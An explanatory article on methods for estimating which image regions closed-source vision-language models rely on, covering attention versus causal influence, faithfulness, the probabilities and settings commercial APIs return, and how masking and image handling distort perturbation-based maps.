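# Estimating what closed-source vision-language models attend to: methods and reliability

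## What an attention estimate for a closed model claims to show

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text, for example to describe photographs, read documents or answer questions about scenes. Companies sell the strongest VLMs as online services and keep them closed, meaning that outsiders can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's learned parameters or internal values. Users often want to know which part of an image an answer came from, and researchers have built several ways to estimate this from outside. They usually call the result an attention map, but "attention" has several meanings, and whether a map is right can depend on which one is meant.

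Suppose a user uploads a photo of a street junction to a closed VLM and asks whether the red car has to stop. The model answers "Yes." The photo shows a stop sign, a white line across the road, a pedestrian at the kerb and a queue of cars with their brake lights on. Any of these could support the answer. The model may have used none of them, since "yes" is a fair guess about most cars at most junctions. A model that relies on the sign should be more reliable at other junctions than one that relies on the brake lights.

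### From photo to answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a modern VLM as having three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder first cuts the image into small squares called patches, an approach that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed could work well for image classification. The encoder then turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers that combine information across patches. The output is a sequence of visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens, the words and pieces of words in the user's question.

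Open models, whose designs are public, show how coarse an attention map can be. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896×896-pixel image into a 64×64 grid of 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes less merging in Alibaba's model, where a small network compresses each 2×2 block of encoder features into one token. Qwen3-VL also feeds visual tokens from three different depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

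Companies that sell access to closed models publish mainly what customers need to predict costs. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to sending images to the Claude models, gives a patch size of 28×28 pixels, so a 1000×1000 photo becomes 1,296 visual tokens. A stop sign 84 pixels wide in that photo would overlap nine to sixteen patches. OpenAI documents 32×32-pixel patches for some of its models.

The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, write the step as

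a_t ~ P(a_t | a_1, a_2, …, a_{t−1}; I, Q)

where I is the image, Q is the question and a_t is the token at position t. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and everything it has written so far, and picks one. It adds that token to the text and repeats.

Some words of an answer depend on the image far more than others. Xing and colleagues showed a painting to LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and asked who painted it. The model answered Leonardo da Vinci, but when they blurred the image completely, it answered Van Gogh. They also measured how the blur changed the probability of each token in the original answer. The probabilities of words such as "was" and "by" hardly changed. Neither did those of the later pieces of the name, because once the model has written the beginning of "Leonardo", it can predict the rest from knowledge of language.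 Explaining where an answer came from therefore mostly means explaining a few of its tokens.

Attention weights belong to the machinery inside each step. In every attention layer, the model updates the vector at each position by mixing in information from other positions, and the weights set the proportions of the mix. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture behind today's language models, gave the formula:

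Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q is a matrix of queries, not the user's question as before. It has one row for each position that is collecting information. K holds one key for each position that information can come from, and V holds the values, which are the information itself. The model computes all three from the current vectors using learned matrices. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1, called the attention weights.

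If three visual tokens, covering the sign, the pedestrian and the sky, have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the token the model is about to generate, softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then adds their value vectors in those proportions.

A real model does this many times over. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, and the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers. Each head in each layer produces a separate set of attention weights for every token the model writes. To get a single attention map, even a researcher with full access has to decide which sets to average and which to discard.

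### Three meanings of attention

The word "attention" comes from psychology, and Lindsay (2020) warns in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* that the relation between biological attention and the machine-learning tool is not always clear. In work on VLMs, people use the word for the weights just described, for the influence of an image region on the answer, and for where a person would look.

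A closed model's attention weights can't be read directly, because the provider's interface does not return them, or worked out from its answers, because many different sets of weights could lead to the same text. Attention weights are also an imperfect guide to what mattered, because each one multiplies a value vector, and a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found no significant correlation between heads' image attention weights and their measured importance in several open models.

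Causal influence concerns what would happen to the answer if the image changed. Let f(I) be a number for how strongly the model gives its original answer to image I. The simplest measure of the influence of a region R is then

influence(R) = f(I) − f(I with R hidden)

In the street case, the user hides the stop sign, asks again and sees whether the answer changes. This definition involves only inputs and outputs, so an outsider can apply it to a closed model. It also allows for cases where no region matters much. Xing and colleagues found that completely blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% on a quarter of the questions in MMVP, a benchmark designed to require the image. A map drawn for one of those answers would still highlight something, even though the image had little influence on the answer.

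Hiding one region at a time can still mislead. If the stop sign and the white line might each be enough for a "yes", hiding either one alone may change nothing, and a careless user would conclude that neither played a part. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by scoring a set of regions on the sum of two measures. The first is how probable the answer is when the model receives only those regions, which tests whether they are sufficient. The second is how improbable the answer becomes when only those regions are missing, which tests whether they are necessary.

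Influence can also take an indirect path that attention weights at the last step would not show. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the model first writes that there is a stop sign on the right, its final "yes" may draw on that sentence and hardly at all on the visual tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore follows contributions through the intermediate text. An outsider who hides the sign and has the model write its whole response again measures the combined effect of both paths.

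Human gaze is the third thing people call attention, and researchers mostly use it as a standard of comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two open models to point to every location they would examine when searching a scene for a target, such as a stop sign. On 2,474 scenes that contained the target, the points from Qwen3-VL had a correlation of 0.73 with where people looked when searching for the same target, and 0.15 with where people looked when viewing the scene freely. Zhang also built maps from the attention weights in the models' layers, and these matched the human data less well than the points did. The same model thus produced two different "attention" maps of the same image, and the one closer to human gaze was a written answer to a question about searching. This match does not establish whether the points show which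 regions the model uses when it answers other questions.

Some studies switch between meanings of "attention" without saying so. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) report on what they call model attention, although they prompted GPT-4o to predict where people would look.

Even when a model's real attention weights are available, a good match with human gaze may not mean that the model concentrates on the same places as people. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small captioning models and compared their weights with the eye movements of 49 people. The two models that wrote text with an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, matched the human data best, reaching 81–89% of the agreement that people show with one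 another. Yet those models spread their weights almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 image positions, while people's gaze was concentrated on the equivalent of roughly 18 to 26. A nearly flat map can still score well because the comparison used rank correlation, which considers the order of the values but not their size. The two transformer models had sharper maps but agreed less with the human data, at 47–74%. Christian and colleagues also point out that people explore a new scene by moving their eyes, whereas a model takes in all the positions at once, so there is no strong reason to expect the two patterns to match.

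### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A saliency map draws these scores over the image, highlighting the regions that scored higher. A black-box estimate is an attribution computed only from what a model returns. Every attention map of a closed model in the street case would be a black-box estimate. It should show causal influence, meaning that changing the highlighted region is more likely to change the answer than changing some other part of the photo.

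*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. An attention map that highlights a stop sign will convince almost anybody. If the model actually relied on the brake lights, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and the user will trust the model at a junction where they should not. The paper suggests that this combination may be the worst case when an explanation carries legal consequences.

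Comparing an attention estimate with human gaze tests its plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those that people draw. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents an attribution method for VLMs, reports both agreement with human attention and faithfulness as evidence for its method. Agreement with human attention is easier to measure because people can supply the reference directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

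### Right and wrong looking

Xing and colleagues illustrate why these distinctions matter. They used the token probabilities and gradients of open models to search for the image region that most reduced the answer's probability when removed and most restored it when put back. Their maps therefore estimate causal influence. For LLaVA-1.5 on counting questions, they show one case where everything goes well and three where something goes wrong.

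In one of these, the map falls on the right objects, but the model still miscounts them. The equivalent in the street photo would be a map centred on the stop sign and an answer of "No." The region influenced the answer, but the model misread it. A user who takes a well-placed map as a sign of a correct answer will miss this failure. When Xing and colleagues sorted 100 random samples by hand, they found that models often failed spatial and reasoning questions even when the focus was on the right region.

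In another case, the map falls on the wrong region and the answer is also wrong, so the map is useful because it shows where the error began. When asked about the colour of a flower, the open model LLaVA-OneVision answered yellow, and its map covered the pistil in the centre instead of the petals.

The remaining pattern is a correct answer based on an irrelevant region, such as a "Yes" in the street case that depends on the brake lights. Accuracy tests cannot reveal this, and Xing and colleagues warn that such a model may generalise poorly. The two standards for a map also conflict most in this case. The map will score badly on resemblance to human gaze, although it may show exactly what the model used and be the most useful of the maps.

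In the hand-sorted sample, "irrelevant" means that the region did not match human intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. When a map is surprising, the model may have relied on a misleading cue, it may have made sensible use of context that people overlook, or the map may be wrong. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, traced causal effects inside VLMs and found that the visual tokens with the most effect often lie outside the target region, which gives some reason to take the first two possibilities seriously. These tokens may lie outside the target partly because the encoder mixes patches before the language model receives them, so a token over the road may carry information about the sign. Hiding pixels avoids this problem because it changes the photo before any mixing.

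Xing and colleagues also compared their maps with maps of human attention on the same images. The overlap was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation was about −0.2. Their method rewards small highlighted areas, which may partly explain the low overlap. They see a model's focus as a property of the model that need not resemble a person's, so they don't treat the mismatch as a fault in either the models or the maps.

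Researchers can estimate what a closed model attends to in three ways. The first is to alter the image and see how the output changes, and only this method measures influence on the model's own answer. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and Jackson, 2026) finds a concept in an image, masks it and measures how much the black-box model's output changes. The second is to compute a map from an open model's internals or probabilities and assume that the closed model depends on the same regions. The third is to ask the closed model which parts of the image it used.

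## What the provider's interface returns and which tools it rules out

An outsider can use only the methods that the provider's response supports. Programs send an image, a question and some settings to a closed VLM through an API (application programming interface). The response always contains the model's text and occasionally contains probabilities. Before responding, the service also takes steps that the user doesn't see, some of which can change a map.

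### Four levels of access

The fullest access is to the model's weights. Anyone who holds them can read every internal value and compute gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a pixel or an internal value changed slightly. Attention maps need the internal values. Grad-CAM, a method first developed for image classifiers, needs the gradients as well. It takes one layer of the network, in which each feature k has a grid of values A_k over the image, and computes

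map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

where α_k is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that feature, averaged over the grid. Features that push the score up get a positive α_k, so the places where they are active light up on the map.

At the next level, the user has no internals but can supply any text and learn how probable the model considers it. This is enough to measure the influence of a region on a fixed answer. If a_1, …, a_n are the tokens of the original answer, and I′ is the photo with the region hidden, the user needs

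log P(a_1, …, a_n | I′, Q) = Σ_t log P(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1}; I′, Q)

The answer stays the same while the image changes, so the sum shows how far the altered image still supports the original words.

A more restricted interface returns probabilities only for text the model has just generated. Google offered this in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) showed developers how to use it. The interface returned a logprob, the natural logarithm of a probability, for each token the model chose and for up to 20 alternatives at each position. In Dong's example, a model classifies a lukewarm restaurant comment as "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214 (a probability of about 98%). The alternatives "Positive" and "Negative" have logprobs of −4.8219 (about 0.8%) and −5.6293 (about 0.4%).

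With text-only access, the user sees only the written answer. Suppose that hiding the stop sign lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.60. Access to probabilities would show an influence of 0.35, but a single text-only request will probably return "Yes" again, so the sign will seem to have had no influence. The user can still detect the difference by comparing how often the model says "Yes" with and without the sign, but this takes many more requests.

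| Method | What it uses | Lowest level of access that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Attention weights from the model's layers | Weights and internal values |
| Grad-CAM and other gradient methods | Internal features, gradients or both | Weights and gradients |
| Probability-based perturbation | The probability of the original answer for each altered image | Probabilities for any supplied text; for one-word answers, probabilities for generated text often suffice |
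| Text-based perturbation | The written answer to each altered image | Text only |
| Self-report | The model's written statement about which regions it used | Text only |

### Why some "black-box" methods fail on commercial services

Researchers often call a method "black-box" because it needs no gradients. The label made sense for image classifiers, which return a score for every class in a fixed list, whatever the image. If a classifier ranks "dog" first and the user then hides the dog's head, the new output still includes a score for "dog", even if "cat" now ranks first.

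A VLM has no such list. When the answer changes, the interface returns information about the new answer, but the user needs the probability of the original one. EAGLE, which Chen and colleagues used to test whether regions are sufficient and necessary, also requires the original answer's probability.

When answers are short, the probabilities returned for generated text can be used to estimate how much part of an image influences the answer. Suppose the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.90, but answers "No" when a sign in the image is hidden. If "Yes" is still listed among the alternatives at 0.28, the sign's influence is 0.90 − 0.28 = 0.62. If "Yes" isn't listed, the user learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

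Longer answers are harder to score. If the original answer was "The car has to stop" and the new one is "The car can continue", they differ from the third word. The list of alternatives may still show how probable "has" was at that point, but it can't show the probability of "to stop" after "has", because the model never wrote "has". If the interface lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, the user can supply the original answer one token at a time and read the next token's probability from the list. This is slow, since a ten-token answer and 100 altered images require 1,000 requests.

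### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

OpenAI withholds logprobs whenever a model reasons before answering. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user traced the restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI's documentation confirms the restriction for newer models. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature, the setting that controls randomness (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026).

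Some of OpenAI's cheaper models may still return logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, an undated guide, tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless they have set "reasoning effort" to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, which implies that they can still return logprobs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept it. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, neither does GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. If OpenAI has kept the same rule, its newest flagship model returns text only.

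An API that accepts requests for logprobs may not return useful ones. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several earlier models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's logprob, but gave a server error when a user asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 later began returning 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The chosen token's logprob alone is of little use for estimating attention once the model's answer has changed, because the original answer will then be among the alternatives.

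Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that logprobs disappeared when the request fixed the format of the answer. The same greeting to GPT-5.1 returned nine logprobs without a required format and none with one. This is inconvenient because fixing the format is an obvious way to get one-word answers that are easy to compare.

Google once offered logprobs for its Gemini models but has been withdrawing them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then failed with a message that the model did not support logprobs. A second thread, *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, reports that the same code worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash one day and failed the next. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was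 a bug or a decision, the reply on Google's forum was that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs. The exchange is undated and does not mention Gemini 4, so anyone planning to use that model should send a test request first.

Anthropic lets developers reach its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, an undated Anthropic document recent enough to cover Claude Fable 5.2, lists how the service handles each setting. The service ignores a request for logprobs and returns an empty field instead of an error. A program that reads the empty field as zero would find the same score for every altered image and draw a flat map. The document directs developers to Anthropic's native API for several other missing features, but not for logprobs.

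As of late 2026, anyone explaining an answer from one of these companies' most capable models should expect to have access only to text. A user who needs probabilities can choose a weaker model or turn reasoning off, but the resulting map then applies to that model or setting. For example, a map of GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off is not evidence about Terra at its default setting, where it reasons before answering.

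### Probabilities for yes-or-no questions

In October 2026, OpenAI restored part of the missing access with a separate service, the Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna and accepts text and images. OpenAI's *Decisions* describes it as a way to check conditions, select from fixed options and score material against a rubric. Condition checking matters most here. According to the news report *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), when a developer submits a condition, the service returns an estimated probability that it is true.

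A user could submit the condition "the red car has to stop" with the original photo, and again with the sign hidden. The difference between the two probabilities measures the sign's influence. The model doesn't have to write the same answer twice for this comparison to work. In *Release*, Willison (2026) gives a price of 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output, so a thousand altered copies would cost ten cents if each photo took 1,000 tokens.

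Willison submitted a photo of two pelicans and asked whether it contained any mammals, and the service returned a probability of 0.0. Hiding a pelican could only raise that probability or leave it unchanged. If every altered copy also returned 0.0, the map would be blank even if the model had attended closely to both birds. The method can show more when the answer is less certain, because the probability can then move in either direction.

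The probability describes GPT-6 Luna's judgement, so it can't explain what GPT-6 Astra wrote about the same photo. Judging a stated condition is also a different task from answering an open question. A model that can't name a picture's painter might still agree that it was Leonardo if someone suggests him, and it might use other parts of the picture to do so.

It is safer to send each altered copy in a separate request. A single request can hold up to 400 questions, and OpenAI has allowed developers since 22 October 2026 to attach images to individual questions, but if the copies share a request, the model might draw on one in which the sign is still visible.

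### Resizing and tiling

A service may shrink a large image before the model receives it, or cut it into tiles that the encoder processes separately. Users then choose regions on a different image from the one the model processes. If a service shrinks a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a stop sign 84 pixels across becomes 21 pixels across, which is narrower than one of Claude's 28-pixel patches. Hiding the sign may then change nothing because it was barely visible in the resized image.

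Image-resizing policies differ between models and change over time. OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 models accept images at their original dimensions if the developer sets the image's "detail" to "original" or "auto". Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores the detail setting. If a program sends the same photo to both companies, they can therefore process it at different resolutions.

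Resizing often shows up in the number of input tokens, which services report for billing. On Claude, a 2000×2000 photo would take 5,184 tokens at full size, four times as many as a 1000×1000 one. A much lower count means the service shrank it. Another sign is an object that has no influence in the full photo but a strong influence when the user uploads a crop around it. Tiling is harder to detect, but a sudden step along a straight line, at the same position in the maps for many photos, is a reason to suspect it.

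The simplest precaution is to resize the photo to dimensions that the service will not change, then hide regions. Every altered copy should have the same dimensions and file format as the original. The user should record both, along with the detail setting and the input token count for each request.

### Hidden reasoning and instructions

Claude 5 models reason by default before they answer. Anthropic does not return this reasoning through the compatibility layer, and its native API can return a summary. Hidden reasoning creates a problem for attribution that logprobs wouldn't solve. If r stands for a piece of reasoning the model might write, the probability of the answer a is

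P(a | I, Q) = Σ_r P(r | I, Q) · P(a | r; I, Q)

The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, but a logprob for the final answer would give only the last factor for the one the model happened to write.

In the street case, suppose the model concludes that the car must stop in 90% of its attempts, but in only 50% when the user hides the sign. Once it has written that conclusion, it answers "Yes" with a probability of perhaps 0.99, whether or not the sign is visible. Comparing the logprobs of two "Yes" answers would show no influence. The sign's true influence is about 0.4, which the user can find only by running the whole process many times and counting the answers. For a reasoning model, repeated text-only queries may therefore measure influence better than a single logprob.

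An output token count far larger than that of the visible answer is a sign of hidden reasoning. Users should keep the reasoning effort the same throughout and record it, the token counts and any summary of the reasoning. Large differences in token count between altered copies of an image suggest that hiding a region made the question harder, even where the answer stayed the same.

Consumer apps can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's question. An instruction to be cautious about road safety might push the model towards "Yes" whatever the photo shows, and every region would then seem unimportant. If the same photo and question get different answers in the app and through the API, a system prompt is one possible cause. The problem is smaller for developers who write their own system prompts, but Anthropic's compatibility layer moves all such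 instructions to the beginning of the conversation, so the model may read them in a different order from the one the developer wrote. The experiment's record should state which interface the requests went through and include the full text of every instruction the user sent.

### Refusals

A service may decline to answer about one version of a photo after answering about another. If a user covers the pedestrian with a black rectangle and the service refuses to answer, a program that only checks for the original "Yes" will give the pedestrian the highest possible influence. But the altered photo may have set off a safety filter, and the test hasn't measured how the pedestrian affected the model's judgement about the car.

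Refusals usually appear as a cluster of short, similar replies that don't address the question. Some interfaces report them in a separate field, but Anthropic's compatibility layer always leaves that field empty, so a program using it has to find refusals in the text. Users should keep every reply in full, mark refusals as missing data and report how many occurred for each region. A reply such as "I can't tell, because part of the image is covered" belongs in a third category. It is an answer, and its uncertainty may be a real effect of losing the region, but it also mentions the alteration.

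### Answers that vary

Users often try to make a model repeatable by setting its temperature to zero. If the model gives each possible next token i a score z_i, the temperature T enters the softmax like this:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1, and the model should always choose it.

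The newest models don't let users lower the temperature. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, and Anthropic returns an error for any value below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later. Anthropic also ignores the "seed", a number that some services use to make random choices repeatable. Some variation between identical requests is therefore normal with these models.

Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models add up very long lists of numbers, usually at lower precision. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the software splits up the sums, so a user's result may depend on how busy the service was. The differences are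 tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token, so a small difference has many chances to grow over a long piece of hidden reasoning.

In a map, this variation looks like scattered regions that have no obvious connection to the question and change when the user repeats the experiment. These regions can easily outnumber the ones that really affect the answer. Suppose the model answers "Yes" to the unaltered photo 90% of the time. If the user tests 100 regions that have no influence, hiding each one once, about ten will seem to change the answer.

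Users can measure this background rate by sending the unaltered photo many times under the same settings. An effect no larger than that rate is not evidence of influence. The record should include each raw answer, its time, the temperature if the user could set one, and the number of repeats.

### Models that change under the same name

An experiment with thousands of requests may run for days, and the model can change in the meantime. Providers try to prevent this by offering snapshots, fixed versions that a developer can select by name. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists only one snapshot, "gpt-6-astra", so developers cannot select a dated version. Another OpenAI model name, "chat-latest", points to a model used in ChatGPT and is meant to change. OpenAI updated it on 6 August and 7 October 2026.

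A change can also affect only images. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, without changing the models' names, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both worse at understanding images, and advised developers to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who mapped one region of a photo on 24 September and another on 26 September would have compared two different systems. OpenAI announced the fix, but a user who didn't read the changelog could have detected it only from their own data.

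Users can look for such changes by sending a fixed set of control questions throughout the experiment, which works even when the interface returns only text. The user sends each question, say, 50 times at the start and 50 times at the end, and measures how much the frequencies of the answers differ between the two periods. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the user pools the answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups of 50, and measures the difference again. If the original difference is larger than nearly all of those from a thousand random splits, that is good evidence that something changed.

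Such a test can't identify the cause of a change, and it detects only changes that affect the control questions. These questions should therefore include images similar to those in the experiment. Written questions alone would probably have missed the bug in September. Some should also be difficult for the model, because small changes rarely affect answers that are almost certain.

The order of the requests also matters. If a user tests the left half of a photo on Monday and the right half on Thursday, a change to the service on Wednesday will look like a difference between the two halves. Sending the regions in random order, with unaltered copies of the photo mixed in, spreads the effect of a change over the whole map. For each request, the user should save the date and time, the exact model name in the response and the system fingerprint, a code some services return to identify the configuration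 that produced the answer. Anthropic leaves this field empty in its compatibility layer, so users there have to rely on the control questions to detect changes.

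## Choosing the image regions and how to hide them

Explaining an answer by altering the image requires choosing which regions to test and what to replace them with. Either choice can change the resulting map, even if the model, image and question stay the same.

### Grids, superpixels and objects

The simplest choice is a grid. On a street photo of 1000×1000 pixels, a 10×10 grid gives 100 squares, and the user hides them one at a time. The stop sign, which is 84 pixels wide, will usually straddle two or four of these 100-pixel squares. Hiding a quarter of the sign leaves it easy to recognise, so all four squares may seem unimportant. Smaller squares make this worse, because each one hides less of the sign, and they also require more requests. A grid with one square for each of Claude's visual tokens would have 1,296 squares, and hiding each one 20 times to average out the variation in the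 model's answers would take 25,920 requests.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), at the other extreme, used only three masks for each of 200 images. Each was a soft-edged black window covering about a third of the image. These masks are enough to compare which broad part of a scene people and models rely on when they describe it, but not to separate the effect of a stop sign from that of a pedestrian next to it.

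Superpixels are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An algorithm computes them from the image alone, and their borders follow visible edges, so a superpixel is unlikely to contain half a sign and half the sky. But superpixels don't correspond to objects. The red of a stop sign and its white letters may fall into different superpixels, and hiding either leaves a recognisable sign. Superpixels require about as many requests as a coarse grid. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) used images that divided into more than 130 superpixels.

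Hiding whole objects takes the fewest requests. If the photo contains eight objects, hiding each one 20 times takes 160 requests, and the resulting map is divided into things that people care about. But the user depends on other models to find the objects. A typical pipeline, from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), passes the main noun phrase from the question to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text describes. A second model, SAM (Segment Anything), turns the box into an exact outline, which the pipeline then widens by four pixels. The detector found nothing for fewer than 3% of the questions in two sets of photos, but for about 19% in HallusionBench, mostly because of questions about charts. In those cases the pipeline altered the whole image, so the results give no information about location.

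Other failures are harder to notice. If the question is whether the red car has to stop, this pipeline will look for the car and never test the sign. A pipeline that lists every object would probably find the sign and the pedestrian, but it might leave out the white line and treat the brake lights as part of the cars. A map can't show the influence of an untested region, so it makes sense to lay a coarse grid over the parts of the image that no object covers.

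Tokas and colleagues use SigLIP, a model that represents text and images as comparable vectors, instead of a detector. They describe a concept in words and use the model to score how well each image patch matches the description. They hide the patches that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the image's average, which is about 7% of all patches. This works for concepts without a clear outline, such as smiling. But because the threshold is relative to the other patches in the image, some patches will usually pass it even if the image doesn't contain the concept.

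| Regions | Detail | Requests to hide each region once | Dependence on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 grid | 100-pixel squares that often split objects | 100 | None |
| One square per visual token | 28-pixel squares, each hiding very little | 1,296 | None |
| Superpixels | Areas of similar colour that follow edges | About 130 | None, only a colour-based algorithm |
| Segmented objects | Whole objects | One per object, perhaps 8 | High: the map omits whatever the detector misses |

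The borders of any region should account for the encoder's patches. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) maps object outlines onto a 24×24 grid of tokens and counts a token as part of the object if even one pixel overlaps. A tester who knows the patch size can widen a mask in the same way, so that no patch still shows part of the hidden object.

### What to put in place of a region

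A closed model accepts only complete images, so the user has to fill the hidden region, most simply with a flat colour. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared four flat colours in a method that masks parts of an image to check whether LLaVA-1.5 has mentioned an object that isn't there. Mid-grey, with a value of 128 in each colour channel, worked better than black, white or the average colour of ImageNet, a large photo collection. That average is a brownish grey (123, 116, 103), so the result is stronger evidence against very dark and very bright fills than for one exact shade.

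Blur avoids the hard-edged block but can leave the evidence visible. A blurred stop sign is still a red blob on a pole at a junction. When Jain and colleagues heavily blurred entire photos, they could still roughly tell what the photos showed.

No filling suits every image, so Tokas and colleagues try seven on each one, including blur, black, white, the average colour and a shift in hue. Let φ(x) be SigLIP's vector for the original image, φ(x_f) its vector after filling f, and v the vector for the concept. They keep the filling that maximises

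cos(φ(x) − φ(x_f), v)

The subtraction gives the change the edit made, and the cosine is highest when this change points in the same direction as the concept. If a black square hides the sign but also makes the photo look strange, the change will include that strangeness and the score will fall. However, a filling that hides a sign from SigLIP may not hide it from a closed model. Maps of different photos also become harder to compare, since each photo may be edited differently.

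A filling can also look like an object. In *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025) used an advertisement in which a boy on a sofa in the jungle looks at a panda with a laptop. After they covered the panda with a black box, a model described a large black rectangle and concluded that the boy was looking at a TV. The box itself caused part of the change, but a user who measured only how much the answer changed would attribute all of it to hiding the panda.

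Masking can also give an object too low a score. If the model can guess the hidden object from its surroundings, the score will be low even if the model relied on that object in the original photo. In an example from *MM-R³* (2024), several models had to name a masked object in a picture of a tree. Some answers named the mask itself, such as "a green square". Others named an orange, and Gemini explained that the branches around the mask made fruit or flowers likely.

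### When the edit itself changes the answer

These are cases of a wider problem called distribution shift. An edited image may look unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Jain and colleagues called the resulting error missingness bias and studied it in image classifiers, before most of today's VLMs existed.

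In one study, researchers removed 16×16-pixel squares from ImageNet photos and compared two model designs. The first was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, so every pixel must have some value. The researchers painted the removed squares black. ResNet-50 then labelled a photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. When they blacked out half of every photo, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. These labels fit the pattern of black squares but have little to do with the rest of the photo.

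The bias also affected explanations. LIME, a common attribution method, hides many random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the results. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would. Blacking out the top-ranked regions also changed the prediction about as often as blacking out random ones, so the rankings were almost uninformative.

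The second design was a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches, like the encoders in modern VLMs. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the removed squares instead of painting the squares black, and most of the bias disappeared. Users of a closed model can't do this, because the interface accepts images as pixels, not tokens. When the researchers painted the squares black, the transformer showed more bias than with deleted tokens, but much less than ResNet-50. A VLM is therefore unlikely to mistake a masked street for a crossword, but it may still show some bias.

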